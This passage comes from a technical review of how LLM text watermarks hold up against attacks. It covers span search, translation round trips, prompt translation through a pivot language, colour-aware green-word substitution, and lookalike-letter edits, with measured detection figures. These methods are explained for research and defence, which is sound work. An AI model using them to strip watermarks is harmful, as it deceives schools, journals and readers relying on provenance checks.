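WaterSeeker thus found almost as many passages as WinMax in about a thousandth of the time. This comparison is more informative than the exact miss rates, because many of the passages had weak watermarks and the researchers counted a passage as found if the reported location overlapped it at all.

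Searching for the watermarked span makes short passages much easier to detect. Using the formula for z with γ = 0.5 and a green share of 0.75, a passage needs about 90 tokens to reach the threshold if the detector tests exactly the right span, but about 950 if it tests a whole document of 10,000 tokens.

Searching a document for watermarked passages still produces extra false alarms. When Pan and colleagues simulated 10,000 unmarked documents, WaterSeeker flagged 0.54% of them, thousands of times the rate for a single span. A university checking many long theses would probably want a stricter threshold, which would make the detector miss more short passages.

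Another approach looks for the boundaries between marked and unmarked text. *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2024) scores how unusual the text around each position is under the watermark key, then looks for sudden changes in the scores. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) improves the scores by estimating how likely the model was to choose each token. Those probabilities depend on the prompt, which the detector usually doesn't have, so the method divides the text into small segments and uses the preceding text in place of the prompt. In tests on Llama 3 and Mistral models, it located the boundaries more accurately than the methods it was compared with.

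### Evidence scattered by human edits

A person who edits a chatbot's answer word by word also produces a mixture, but the remaining evidence is scattered and there may be no long watermarked passage to find. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of editing on Aaronson's scheme. They generated 400-token texts with OPT-1.3B at a low temperature, which weakens the watermark by making the model choose its most likely token more often. At a 1% false positive rate, existing detection caught 87.8% of the unedited texts. Replacing a random 5% of tokens with synonyms lowered this to 64.7%. Replacing the 5% of tokens that carried the strongest evidence, which can only be identified with the key, lowered it to 30.2%.

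Existing detectors for this scheme convert each token's keyed random number into a score and add up the scores. Tokens without evidence of the watermark add only noise. The proposed alternative, Tr-GoF, compares the whole distribution of the keyed numbers with the even spread expected in unmarked text. It looks for the cutoff above which the excess of high numbers is clearest, ignoring the most extreme values because they make the result unstable.

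Tr-GoF helped most when the model had little choice between words. At the lowest temperature tested, existing detectors missed about 60% of unedited 400-token texts, while the best version of Tr-GoF missed about 30%. At a higher temperature, one of the older sum-based detectors beat Tr-GoF on edited texts by about two percentage points on average.

The researchers' theory leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose that a text has n tokens, that a share n^(−a) of them still carries evidence, and that the model's most likely token typically has probability 1 − n^(−b). As n grows, reliable detection is possible if 2a + b < 1, and Tr-GoF achieves it. Adding up scores works only if a + b < 1/2. For example, if a text has 10,000 tokens, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, about 16% of the tokens carry evidence and the model's most likely token typically has a probability of about 97.5%. These values of a and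 b are within the limit for Tr-GoF but not the limit for adding up scores.

When the model has plenty of choice, b is close to 0 and both conditions become a < 1/2. The share of tokens with evidence must then be well above 1/√n, which is the 1/q² rule in another form. A better test can make up for low entropy, but it can't avoid the basic loss of detection power from dilution if the evidence is scattered at random. Tr-GoF also ignores token order, so it doesn't use the fact that a pasted passage has all its evidence in one place.

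### Estimating how much of a text is watermarked

A school or journal may care more about how much of a text is machine-written than about whether any of it is. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, prove that green-token counts alone can't determine this proportion for KGW. If γ = 0.25, a document with a green share of 0.31 could be one-fifth watermarked text with a green share of 0.55, two-fifths watermarked text with a green share of 0.40, or entirely the output of a watermarked model that had very little choice of words. The last case could arise when a model only corrects the spelling in a person's essay, because it mostly has to repeat what the person wrote.

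Aaronson's scheme allows an estimate of the watermarked share because it gives each token a keyed number between 0 and 1 rather than a green or red label. About 10% of the chosen tokens in unmarked text have a number below 0.1, but such low numbers are rare in watermarked text wherever the model had a real choice. If 1,000 tokens include 60 low numbers instead of the expected 100, roughly 60% of the text is unmarked and 40% is watermarked. This method underestimates the watermarked share when the model had little choice, so the researchers correct it with the pattern of scores in watermarked text from a similar open model.

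In tests of the method on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked tokens from OPT-1.3B, the best estimator was off by an average of 0.4 percentage points at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 points for a method that labels each token separately. At a temperature of 0.7, the errors were 3.9 and 12.3 points, respectively.

Errors as small as 0.4 points are plausible only if the estimator pools many texts, and the researchers generated 500 texts of 500 tokens each. Random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of text, so if most of the error is random, the estimate for a single 500-token essay would be off by about 9 points on average. An estimate that rough could distinguish an essay written mostly by the student from one written mostly by the model, but it couldn't enforce a 10% limit.

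The estimate also measures the share of positions that still carry evidence of the watermark, which can be much lower than the share of tokens the model chose. If the watermark hashes the four preceding tokens and someone randomly replaces a fifth of the tokens in a fully watermarked text, the estimate would be about 33%, although the model chose 80% of the final text.

### Hiding machine text and writing with a model

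An attacker can dilute a watermark by surrounding watermarked text with enough other writing. Old human text or the output of an unwatermarked model works as well as the attacker's own writing against a test of the whole document. Searching for marked passages is a good defence if the watermarked text stays in long blocks. Spreading the watermarked text out as single sentences makes the search much less effective, but the attacker then has to make the mixture read naturally.

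Ordinary co-writing can produce the same document. Someone who writes nine paragraphs and asks a model for the tenth hasn't tried to hide anything, and a low score for the whole essay correctly reflects the model's small part in it. WinMax might flag the essay because of that one paragraph, which would also be correct. Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that a homework essay might be acceptable if the student wrote 80% of it but not if the student wrote 10%, while legal briefs might need a limit of 10% machine text. Enforcing such limits requires estimating how much of the text is machine-written, while enforcing a complete ban requires searching for any machine-written passage.

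Wang and Li point out that systems of AI agents may also assign the writing and revision of one document to different models. A detector for one company's watermark counts passages with another company's watermark as unmarked text. If two models with separate watermarks each write half of a report, each detector needs about four times as much text as it would for a report by one model. Wang and Li propose a scheme called ByteMark that avoids this problem. All participating companies use a shared key to put the same watermark into the bytes of the text, so passages from different models add to a single score.

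## Translating the text into another language and back

Translation is a harder test than paraphrasing for any watermark that depends on exact tokens, because it keeps almost none of the original wording, while even a thorough paraphrase keeps some. How much of the watermark survives depends mainly on whether the text is translated back into its original language.

### Three ways to translate

In a one-way translation, the model writes in one language, someone translates the text, and the detector checks the translation. People often do this without trying to hide anything, for example when a news site publishes an English article in Indonesian. In a round trip, someone translates the text into a second language, called the pivot, and then back.

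In the third case, a user who wants an English essay translates the prompt into Chinese, gets a watermarked Chinese answer and translates it into English. Although the process starts and ends in English, the watermarked text is translated only one way, so hardly any of the Chinese tokens the model chose remain for the detector to check.

Suppose a model writes "Plants use sunlight to turn carbon dioxide into sugar". A French translation is "Les plantes utilisent la lumière du soleil pour transformer le dioxyde de carbone en sucre", which shares no words with the English. A KGW detector hashes the French tokens to get its green lists. The lists that the model used had no influence on which French tokens appear, so each token is green only by chance.

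Names, numbers and quoted phrases often survive translation unchanged, at least between languages with the same alphabet. They help the detector little because names and dates carry little of the watermark even in the original text. Under KGW, the first token of each also has a new context, so its colour may change, while under Unigram any token that survives keeps its colour. Word order may also survive, but a green-list detector doesn't measure it.

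Translating the French sentence back might give "Plants use sunlight to transform carbon dioxide into sugar". If each word is one token and h = 1, only "transform" and "carbon" lose their old colours. With h = 4, "dioxide", "into" and "sugar" lose theirs too. For plain prose like this, a round trip is a fairly light paraphrase, because many words and stock phrases have one obvious translation in each direction.

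### Asking in Chinese for an English answer

*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) began with one-way translation. Two models, Llama-2-7B and the Chinese-English model Baichuan-7B, wrote 200-token responses to 500 English prompts, and GPT-3.5 translated them into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. The researchers tested three watermarks. KGW used the "minimum" rule with four context tokens. The unbiased watermark, UW, hashes the last five tokens but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. SIR replaces the hash with a neural network that favours similar tokens after passages with similar meanings.

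The researchers measured how much translation changed each text's watermark score, as a percentage of the original score, so a score that falls to zero counts as 100%. The average change for KGW was 93% on Baichuan-7B and 90% on Llama-2-7B. SIR did slightly better, at 90% and 84%. For KGW, the scores before and after translation were almost uncorrelated, so texts with strong watermarks were hardly more likely to score high after translation than texts with weak ones.

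Next, He and colleagues tested an attack that translates the prompt. Baichuan-7B summarised news stories and answered Reddit questions, with Chinese as the pivot language and 500 examples of each task. The AUC was 0.61 for KGW, 0.54 for UW and 0.67 for SIR. Unedited KGW text of similar length usually has an AUC above 0.99. An ordinary round trip and a paraphrase, both by GPT-3.5, weakened detection less. The researchers attribute this to the word sequences that those attacks leave in place.

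An AUC of 0.61 indicates a signal so weak that using a longer text would help little. If marked and unmarked scores follow normal curves of equal width, this AUC corresponds to an average z of about 0.4 in 200 tokens. Raising that to 4 would take about 20,000 tokens, and would work only if the small difference in scores comes from the key rather than from some other difference between the two sets of texts.

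The attack did little or no harm to the quality of the text as measured by ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference answer. For KGW, the score rose from 14.2 to 19.0 on summaries and fell from 19.0 to 18.2 on answers to questions. He and colleagues suspect that the summaries improved because Baichuan-7B writes better in Chinese than in English. An attacker using a model that is weak in the pivot language would probably get worse text.

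### Giving a word and its translation the same colour

For a green token to stay green in translation, a word and its translation must have the same colour, and equivalent contexts in the two languages must produce the same lists. SIR roughly meets the second condition if its measure of meaning works across languages. X-SIR, by He and colleagues, extends SIR to meet the first as well.

X-SIR looks up the model's tokens in a bilingual dictionary, links each pair of translations and gives every token in a linked group the same colour. If "sugar" and "sucre" are in one group and the model picks "sugar" because it is green, "sucre" should also be green in the French version. In tests on translations into Chinese and Japanese and on the Chinese-pivot attack, X-SIR's AUC was on average 0.22 higher than SIR's, and its TPR at a lenient FPR of 10% was 45 percentage points higher.

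X-SIR's gains were much smaller for French and German than for Chinese and Japanese, which Baichuan-7B's vocabulary covers better. The dictionary contains only whole words, so a word that the model splits into pieces gets no group.

### Four watermarks in four languages

In *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations*, Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested X-SIR alongside KGW, Unigram and Aaronson's keyed sampling scheme. They considered deliberate attacks as well as ordinary use, such as a lecturer setting questions in English but accepting answers in the students' own language.

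The models generated text in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian, which was then translated with the free OPUS-MT programs. Before translation, every scheme had an AUC of at least 0.99 in every language. The table gives the AUC after a one-way translation.

| Direction | KGW (h = 1) | Unigram | Aaronson's scheme (h = 4) | X-SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Arabic | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
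| English to Chinese | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| English to Indonesian | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Arabic to English | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Chinese to English | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Indonesian to English | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

These figures come from 100 texts per test, so an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. Most of the results for KGW and Aaronson's scheme are therefore hard to tell from guessing. Unigram had the highest average AUC, 0.68, compared with 0.64 for X-SIR, the only one of the four schemes designed to survive translation.

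However, Unigram's lead may not come from the watermark. Its fixed list gives every common Chinese word a permanent colour, so Chinese text in general may score higher or lower than English text, whoever wrote it. The paper compares translated watermarked texts with unwatermarked texts, but doesn't mention translating the unwatermarked ones. If they were not translated, part of the 0.77 could reflect the change of language.

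X-SIR did far better on round trips. Its detection AUC for English text was 0.94 after translation through Arabic or Chinese and 0.96 after translation through Indonesian. For text originally in one of those three languages and translated through English, the AUC was between 0.79 and 0.84.

Al Ghanim and colleagues conclude that watermarks are easier to detect in text that starts in English. An earlier version of the paper, *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2025), concluded instead that they are easier to detect in translations into English than in translations out of it. The one-way results support neither claim, since the AUC averages 0.62 in both directions. On round trips, however, X-SIR's watermark is easier to detect when the text starts in English.

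The explanation given for X-SIR's weakness suggests why. Some tokenizers store non-English words in an encoded form that doesn't match the dictionary, so some groups contain only English tokens. These groups can't link "sugar" to its Arabic equivalent, but they can still preserve the watermark when a text returns to English with one synonym in place of another.

### Translating the text before testing it

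X-SIR's AUC was 0.58 for English text translated into Arabic and 0.94 after the text was translated back into English. A detector could therefore recover much of the watermark by first translating the text back, as Al Ghanim and colleagues suggest, but they point out that this requires knowing the original language.

In *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, Mohamed and Gubri (2025) propose STEAM, a method that addresses that problem by searching 133 candidate languages for the one that best restores the watermark. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next language to try based on earlier scores, so it doesn't need to try them all. They report average gains of 0.23 in AUC and 37% in TPR at a 1% FPR.

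The same approach could work when an attacker asks the question in Chinese and translates the answer into English, because translating it back into Chinese completes a round trip. But trying many languages raises the risk of false alarms, as WinMax's search through spans does, so the threshold has to account for the number of languages tried.

### Watermarks that follow meaning

Another approach makes a token's score depend on what the token means. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) presents DEW, a scheme that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words or passages with similar meanings close together. DEW computes one embedding for each candidate token and another for the last three tokens of the text. It scrambles both with the secret key, then measures how closely they point in the same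 direction. A good match raises the token's logit and a bad match lowers it. The detector adds up the same match scores over the whole text.

A hash gives unrelated results for "sugar" and the German "Zucker". The two words should have similar embeddings, so translating the token changes its score under DEW only somewhat. Translating the context should also change its embedding only somewhat, because DEW embeds it with a multilingual model.

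Llama-3.2-3B wrote 200-token continuations, which GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased or translated into another language but not back. The table gives the share of texts detected at a nominal FPR of 1% for six of the schemes tested. The DEW results are for the stronger of its two settings. Like SIR, ATW uses the meaning of the preceding text but not that of the candidate tokens.

| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrased | In German | In French |
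|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| SIR | 97.4% | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| X-SIR | 91.9% | 58.6% | 29.3% | 21.3% |
| DEW | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

After translation, KGW and SynthID-Text were detected barely better than chance. ATW withstood paraphrasing better than any other scheme but failed after translation, as expected if each token's colour also has to survive it. GPT-4o-mini preferred unwatermarked text slightly more often than text watermarked with DEW or KGW, and by almost the same margin for both, so DEW's advantage over KGW didn't come from noticeably worse text.

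Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the German and French figures. They set the thresholds on unmarked English text and translated only the watermarked texts, so it is unknown how many unmarked German texts the detectors would flag at those thresholds. Some of the detections may therefore be false alarms. This could be why SIR caught a fifth of the translations even though it doesn't give a word and its translation the same colour.

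In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested watermarks that a third party can add through the prompt, without access to the model. Depending on the instruction, the model should favour certain tokens, use words that start with certain letters, or start successive sentences with letters that spell a secret string. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B to follow such instructions, then translated its answers into French and back.

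The AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.932 for the chosen tokens, from 0.999 to 0.977 for the first letters of words and from 0.999 to 0.979 for the sentence openings. The paper gives the largest loss as 0.065, but its table shows 0.061. None of these signals depends on a hash of neighbouring tokens, so changing a word doesn't affect the signal in the words after it. A word's first letter can also stay the same when its ending changes, and sentence-by-sentence translation often keeps the openings.

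The losses are probably larger at a strict threshold. If the detection scores follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.932 corresponds to a TPR of about 41% at 1% FPR, compared with a measured TPR of 94% before translation. For the other two signals, the TPR would fall from nearly 100% to about 70%.

A watermark can also survive a round trip more easily than the one-way translations in the DEW tests. The favoured tokens are all English, and French words often start with different letters from their English equivalents ("house" becomes "maison"), so both the token and first-letter signals would probably disappear if the text stayed in French.

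### Why some languages do more damage than others

He and colleagues did not find that French and German translations keep more of the watermark than Chinese and Japanese ones, even though French and German are closer to English. For KGW on Llama-2-7B, the average change in score was 85% in Chinese, 88% in Japanese, 91% in French and 95% in German, so the watermark survived somewhat better in Chinese and Japanese.

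Al Ghanim and colleagues' Indonesian results fit the idea better. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, and X-SIR survived translation between Indonesian and English better than between English and Arabic or Chinese. However, they used one model for Arabic and another for Chinese and Indonesian, so the models' vocabularies could also explain part of the difference. For English text translated into another language and back, the choice of intermediate language made almost no difference.

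The effect of translator quality is harder to assess, because none of these studies changed the translator while keeping the texts and languages fixed. The closest comparison is between two studies that translated KGW text from Chinese into English. The detection AUC was 0.61 with GPT-3.5 in one and 0.60 with OPUS-MT in the other, but the studies also used different models and KGW settings. Translator quality therefore seems to matter little for one-way translation, presumably because even a poor translator replaces nearly every token.

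Better translation could make a round trip either more or less likely to remove the watermark. A literal translator is more likely to restore the original words than a fluent one who rephrases them, but a bad translator may drop or garble sentences. Al Ghanim and colleagues suggest that changes in text length may explain some of the variation between languages for Unigram and X-SIR.

For X-SIR and similar schemes, there is clearer evidence that the model's vocabulary explains why they fail in some languages. Mohamed and Gubri found that watermarks based on groups of translated words fail in languages for which the tokenizer has few whole words. These languages tend to have less training data, whether or not they resemble English.

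When the attacker translates the prompt, the attack's success also depends on how well the model can watermark text in the pivot language. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B rewrite Wikipedia paragraphs with a version of Aaronson's scheme. With a strong watermark, the rewrites kept less of the original meaning in Spanish, French and Russian than in English. The paper suggests that this is because the model was trained mostly on English, although the automatic measure of meaning may also be less accurate in other languages.

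Grammar and script could also affect a watermark's strength. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) argues that the placement of a watermark's evidence should depend on the language's word forms, word order and script. A watermark tuned only on English may therefore be weaker in the pivot language before anyone translates the answer.

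## How many words must be replaced: substitution and span-replacement tests

Translation replaces nearly every token, but an attacker can also change only some of the words. Researchers study this attack by setting an edit budget, the share of words or tokens the attacker may change. How much a given budget weakens the watermark depends on whether the attacker knows which words carry it.

### Refilling masked words

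In their first paper on KGW, Kirchenbauer and colleagues automated blind word replacement with T5-Large, a language model trained to fill gaps in text. Their program hides a random word and uses T5 to generate 20 candidates for the gap. If any candidate differs from the original word, the program inserts it. It repeats this until it reaches the replacement budget, runs out of alternatives or hits a limit on attempts.

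The researchers attacked nearly 500 texts of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and a hash context of one token. They also attacked texts generated with beam search, which compares several possible continuations and keeps the most likely one. Beam search produces more green tokens than ordinary sampling. The table lists the detection rates and the average z that the survival rule predicts for the sampled texts, which averaged 159.5 green tokens before the attack.

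| Budget | Sampled texts caught at z = 4 | Sampled texts caught at z = 5 | Predicted average z, sampled texts | Beam-search texts caught at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 97.7% | 8.4 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 81.9% | 57.7% | 6.8 | 83.4% |
| 30% | 35.3% | 12.7% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| 50% | 9.4% | 2.9% | 2.1 | 46.4% |
| 70% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 0.8 | 29.9% |

The rule is roughly right for the sampled texts, but somewhat optimistic. If the scores are normally distributed, the detection rates at the two thresholds imply an average z of about 5.3 at a 10% budget and 3.5 at 30%. One likely reason for the gap is that T5 replaces words while the detector counts OPT's tokens, so a single replacement can change several tokens.

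The beam-search results don't fit the rule. Even if all 200 tokens were green, z would start at 14.1, and replacing 70% of them should lower it to about 1.3. Yet the detector caught 30% of these texts. The program may have stopped before using its whole budget on some of them. Beam search also tends to repeat phrases, and a repeated pair of tokens has the same colour each time, which makes extreme scores more common. The nominal budget is therefore a poor guide to how much of these texts changed.

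Using longer texts would offset much of the drop in z-score that word replacement caused in the sampled texts. At a 30% replacement budget, tripling the length to 600 tokens would raise the average z-score from about 3.5 to 6, provided that the longer texts kept the same share of their watermark evidence.

### Deletions and insertions

The survival rule describes replacements, but a similar calculation works for deletions and insertions. If someone deletes a random share p of the tokens, a remaining token keeps its evidence only if the h tokens before it also remain. The text is also shorter, so z falls to (1 − p)^(h+½) of its original value. If someone inserts one unrelated token into a random share p of the gaps between tokens, z falls to (1 − p)^h / √(1 + p) of its original value. The table gives the share of z that remains after random edits equal to 20% of the original length.

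| Edit | h = 0 (Unigram) | h = 1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Deletion | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Insertion | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

For the same number of edits, replacement weakens the watermark most, because it removes a token's evidence and adds a token that carries none. But the hash context matters more than the type of edit.

Changing the order of words has no effect on Unigram's score as long as the tokens stay the same, because the detector ignores their order. Under KGW, moving a word changes its context and that of the word after it. Zhao and colleagues tested random swaps, random deletions and synonym replacement at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and Unigram withstood all three better than KGW.

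### What Unigram guarantees

Zhao and colleagues give (1 + γ/2)η/√n as the most that η edits can lower z in a text of n tokens, even if the editor knows the whole green list. However, this formula understates the possible loss. Suppose γ = 0.5 and a text has 400 tokens, of which 300 are green, so that z = 10. An editor who knows the list and replaces 60 green tokens with red ones leaves 240 green tokens and lowers z to 4, but the formula implies that z can't fall below 6.25. The last step of the proof mistakenly omits the factor √(γ(1−γ)) from the denominator of z. With γ = 0.5, including it doubles the possible loss. For 40 edits in 400 tokens, the corrected limit is 5, whereas the published formula gives 2.5.

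With this correction, the theorem guarantees that the example text will keep a z of at least 4 after 48 edits, or 12% of its length. For longer texts with the same green share, the guaranteed number of edits approaches 20% of the tokens. The correction therefore does not change the theorem's main conclusion that the number of edits needed to remove the watermark grows in proportion to the length of the text, whatever the editor knows.

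Zhao and colleagues prove a similar limit for KGW with a hash context of one token. Each edit can disturb two neighbouring pairs of tokens, so the 1 + γ/2 in Unigram's limit becomes 2 + γ/2 in KGW's. At γ = 0.5, KGW's possible loss is 1.8 times Unigram's, which is the basis for describing Unigram as twice as robust. The missing factor affects both limits equally, so it doesn't change the comparison.

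The guarantee limits only how far the score can fall. A separate theorem covers how high the score starts, and it assumes two things about the model and the prompt. The model must have enough choice between words on average, and using green tokens early in a text must not make them rarer later. The second assumption can fail, for example when a prompt asks the model to name a colour and then write a poem without mentioning it. Favouring a particular colour word at the start then keeps that word out of the poem.

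The theorem also offers little protection against paraphrasing, which can change most of the tokens while keeping the meaning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is a poor measure of an attacker's effort here, since a language model can make hundreds of changes at once.

### Aligning an edited text with the key

The detector for Kuditipudi and colleagues' watermark aligns a text with a long secret key sequence by scoring how well blocks of the text match stretches of the key. In the strongest version, a block matches well when the key assigns unusually high numbers to its tokens.

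To handle insertions and deletions, the detector can match the next token with the next element of the key, skip a token or skip an element at each step of a comparison. It chooses the combination of these moves with the lowest total penalty. If someone deletes the third token of a text, the detector can skip the third element and match the rest of the text correctly. Without the skip, it would match the fourth token with the third element, and every later token would also be out of place.

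With so many possible alignments, even human writing will match some part of the key fairly well. The detector therefore repeats the search with random keys and counts how often they match the text at least as well as the real one. This gives a p-value, the chance that unmarked text would match this well. But with 5,000 random keys, the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 5,000. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would require about 100,000 searches for each text, unless the provider estimated the rate another way.

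Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the watermark survives random edits to 40–50% of a 35-token text, based on median p-values of 0.01 or less. This is impressive for such short texts, but it means only that the detector would catch at least half of them at a 1% false positive rate. The key had 256 elements, and the replacement or inserted tokens came from the whole vocabulary.

A simpler detector that didn't allow skips handled replacements about as well. It did much worse on insertions and deletions, so the flexible alignment is worth its extra running time for those edits. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the experiments suggest. Its limit on the p-value becomes meaningless once the share of inserted and deleted tokens passes a threshold that falls as the block of text gets longer.

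Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how much choice each model had by averaging one minus the probability of each token that the model chose. The average was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, but only 0.28 for Alpaca-7B. Even without edits, only about a quarter of Alpaca's answers had a p-value of 0.01 or less, although their median length was around 100 tokens.

The random edits in this experiment would make a text unreadable, but they are still a reasonable way to test the detector, because a sensible replacement chosen without the key would usually provide no more evidence of the watermark than a random one. The experiment doesn't test an attacker who can find the tokens with the strongest evidence and replace those first.

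### Replacing the green words

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated how much knowing the colours helps an attacker. In their example of 1,000 green tokens, with γ = 0.5 and h = 1, each well-chosen replacement can turn two tokens red, the replaced one and the next. After 200 such replacements, 600 green tokens remain and z is 6.3. After 250, half of the tokens are red and z is zero. If the attacker replaced 250 tokens without knowing the colours, z would be about 18.

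An ordinary KGW text has fewer green tokens to remove. The sampled texts in the T5 experiment averaged about 160 green tokens out of 200, so 30 perfectly chosen replacements, or 15% of the text, would reduce the green count of a typical text to chance level. In practice, many words have no suitable red substitute, and an outsider doesn't know which tokens are green.

Wu and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Bypassing LLM Watermarks with Color-Aware Substitutions*, showed that an attacker can learn enough about the colours from the watermarked model's own output to replace green words with red ones. They tested KGW with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 on two chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Unigram on Vicuna. A small language model suggested five substitutes for each word, and the attack looked for a red one among them. The method assumes the attacker knows the width of the hash context, but not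 the key, γ or δ.

For Vicuna with h = 4, replacing about 35% of the words brought the AUC below 0.5, meaning attacked texts tended to score lower than unmarked ones. Some texts escaped detection at z = 4 after edits to only 25% of their words. Unigram was harder to defeat than KGW, but the attack worked on it too. The method for inferring colours was far from perfect. In judging whether two words had the same colour or which of them was green, it was right at least half the time, compared with about a third for guessing.

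The attack lowered the AUC further than two existing paraphrasing methods, which left it at 0.86 or higher even with a 50% budget. The comparison is unfair to one of them, repeated paraphrasing, because Wu and Chandrasekaran tested the original text whenever the paraphrase exceeded the budget, so some texts in that group had no edits. Their control is a better comparison because it used the same substitute words without checking their colours. At large budgets, the control also got most texts past the z = 4 threshold, but it didn't consistently bring the AUC below 0.5.

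### Why more text doesn't help

Blind edits move the green share towards γ but not below it on average, so even if they bring z below 4, more text still helps the detector as long as some evidence survives. Colour-aware edits can push the share below γ by adding more red tokens than chance would. The expected z is then negative, and it becomes more negative as the text gets longer.

Suppose γ = 0.25, and blind edits leave 30% of tokens green while colour-aware edits leave 20%. At 200 tokens, the expected scores are 1.6 and −1.6, and a detector with a threshold of 4 would usually miss both texts. At 3,200 tokens, the expected scores are 6.5 and −6.5, so the detector would catch the blindly edited text but be even less likely to catch the other.

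Wu and Chandrasekaran prove that their attack has this effect if it identifies colours correctly, each word is one token and h = 1. Under these conditions, with a green share of 0.5 before the attack and five substitutes per word, their formula gives a green share of about 0.08 in long texts. The real attack does much worse because it often misidentifies colours. The measured AUC is also less conclusive than the proof, because the main test used only 50 samples. If the test also used 50 unmarked texts, an AUC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.06. A value slightly below 0.5 could therefore come from texts that still have a small excess of green tokens, which more text would eventually reveal.

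A provider could also look for scores that are too low. A z of −6.5 is as unlikely in ordinary writing as 6.5, so it would suggest that someone deliberately removed green words. An attacker would have to bring the green share close to γ to avoid both tests, and the margin for error narrows as the text gets longer. At 3,200 tokens, an average score between −4 and 4 requires a green share within about three percentage points of γ. An attacker with unreliable information about the colours might find that difficult.

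### What the replacements do to the text

An edit budget limits how many words change, but one badly chosen word can ruin a sentence. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' T5 experiment, a 30% budget tripled the average perplexity, raising it by about 15 points. They don't report perplexity at 50% or 70%, where detection rates were lowest, so there is no measure of whether that text was still usable.

Zhao and colleagues found even more damage when they tested an attacker who knew Unigram's whole green list. The attacker replaced green words with red synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.84, while the average perplexity rose from 45 to 193. Some green words had no synonym in WordNet, and others had only green ones, which helps explain why the attacker didn't remove the watermark despite knowing the whole list. When the attacker estimated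 the list from samples of text, the AUC was 0.93 or higher and the perplexity was between 125 and 189.

The researchers conclude that the watermark remains somewhat effective even against an attacker who knows the list. But if the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.84 means that the detector would catch only about 18% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. At that threshold, the attack may have hidden most of the texts, though it also made them much less fluent.

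Synonym databases and language models lead to different mistakes. A program that takes synonyms from a database without checking the context might replace "plants" with "factories" in a sentence about photosynthesis. A language model that fills gaps would probably avoid that, but it inserts a word that fits the sentence, which may not mean the same as the original. In "the medicine is safe for children", it might replace "children" with "adults". The new sentence is just as fluent, so perplexity wouldn't reveal the error.

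Wu and Chandrasekaran used a gap-filling model to suggest substitutes, and measured similarity in meaning by the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the texts. At a 40% budget, the similarity to the original was 0.88 for KGW with the ordinary hash and 0.87 for the control, so choosing words by colour did no extra harm by this measure. Five rounds of unrestricted paraphrasing scored 0.54. Part of that gap may reflect drift in meaning, but a text that keeps most of its original words may also score well despite a few serious errors. A reader would have to check the names, numbers and claims to know whether an attack with a 35% budget had left the text accurate.

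## Typos, lookalike letters and other character edits

An attacker can change a word's tokens by altering a single letter, and readers may not notice. Researchers have tested typos, missing and swapped letters, invisible characters, and lookalike letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". In *SilverSpeak* (2024), lookalike letters reduced seven detectors to roughly the level of guessing, including six that didn't look for a watermark.

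### How one letter becomes several tokens

A tokenizer has single tokens for common words but not for most misspellings of them. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "letter", which is one token. Replacing the first "t" with "ť" may cause the tokenizer to split the word into "le", "ť" and "ter".

Suppose the sentence is "The letter arrived on Monday", each word is one token and h = 1. The edit splits "letter" into three new tokens whose colours depend on chance. The colour of "arrived" now depends on chance too, because it follows "ter" instead of "letter". "On" still follows "arrived", so the rest of the sentence keeps its colours. With h = 4, the edit would affect the four tokens after the altered word.

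Changing more letters can break a word into more tokens. In their first paper on KGW, Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that replacing the "i" and the "s" in "Lighthouse" with Cyrillic lookalikes takes the word from two tokens to nine.

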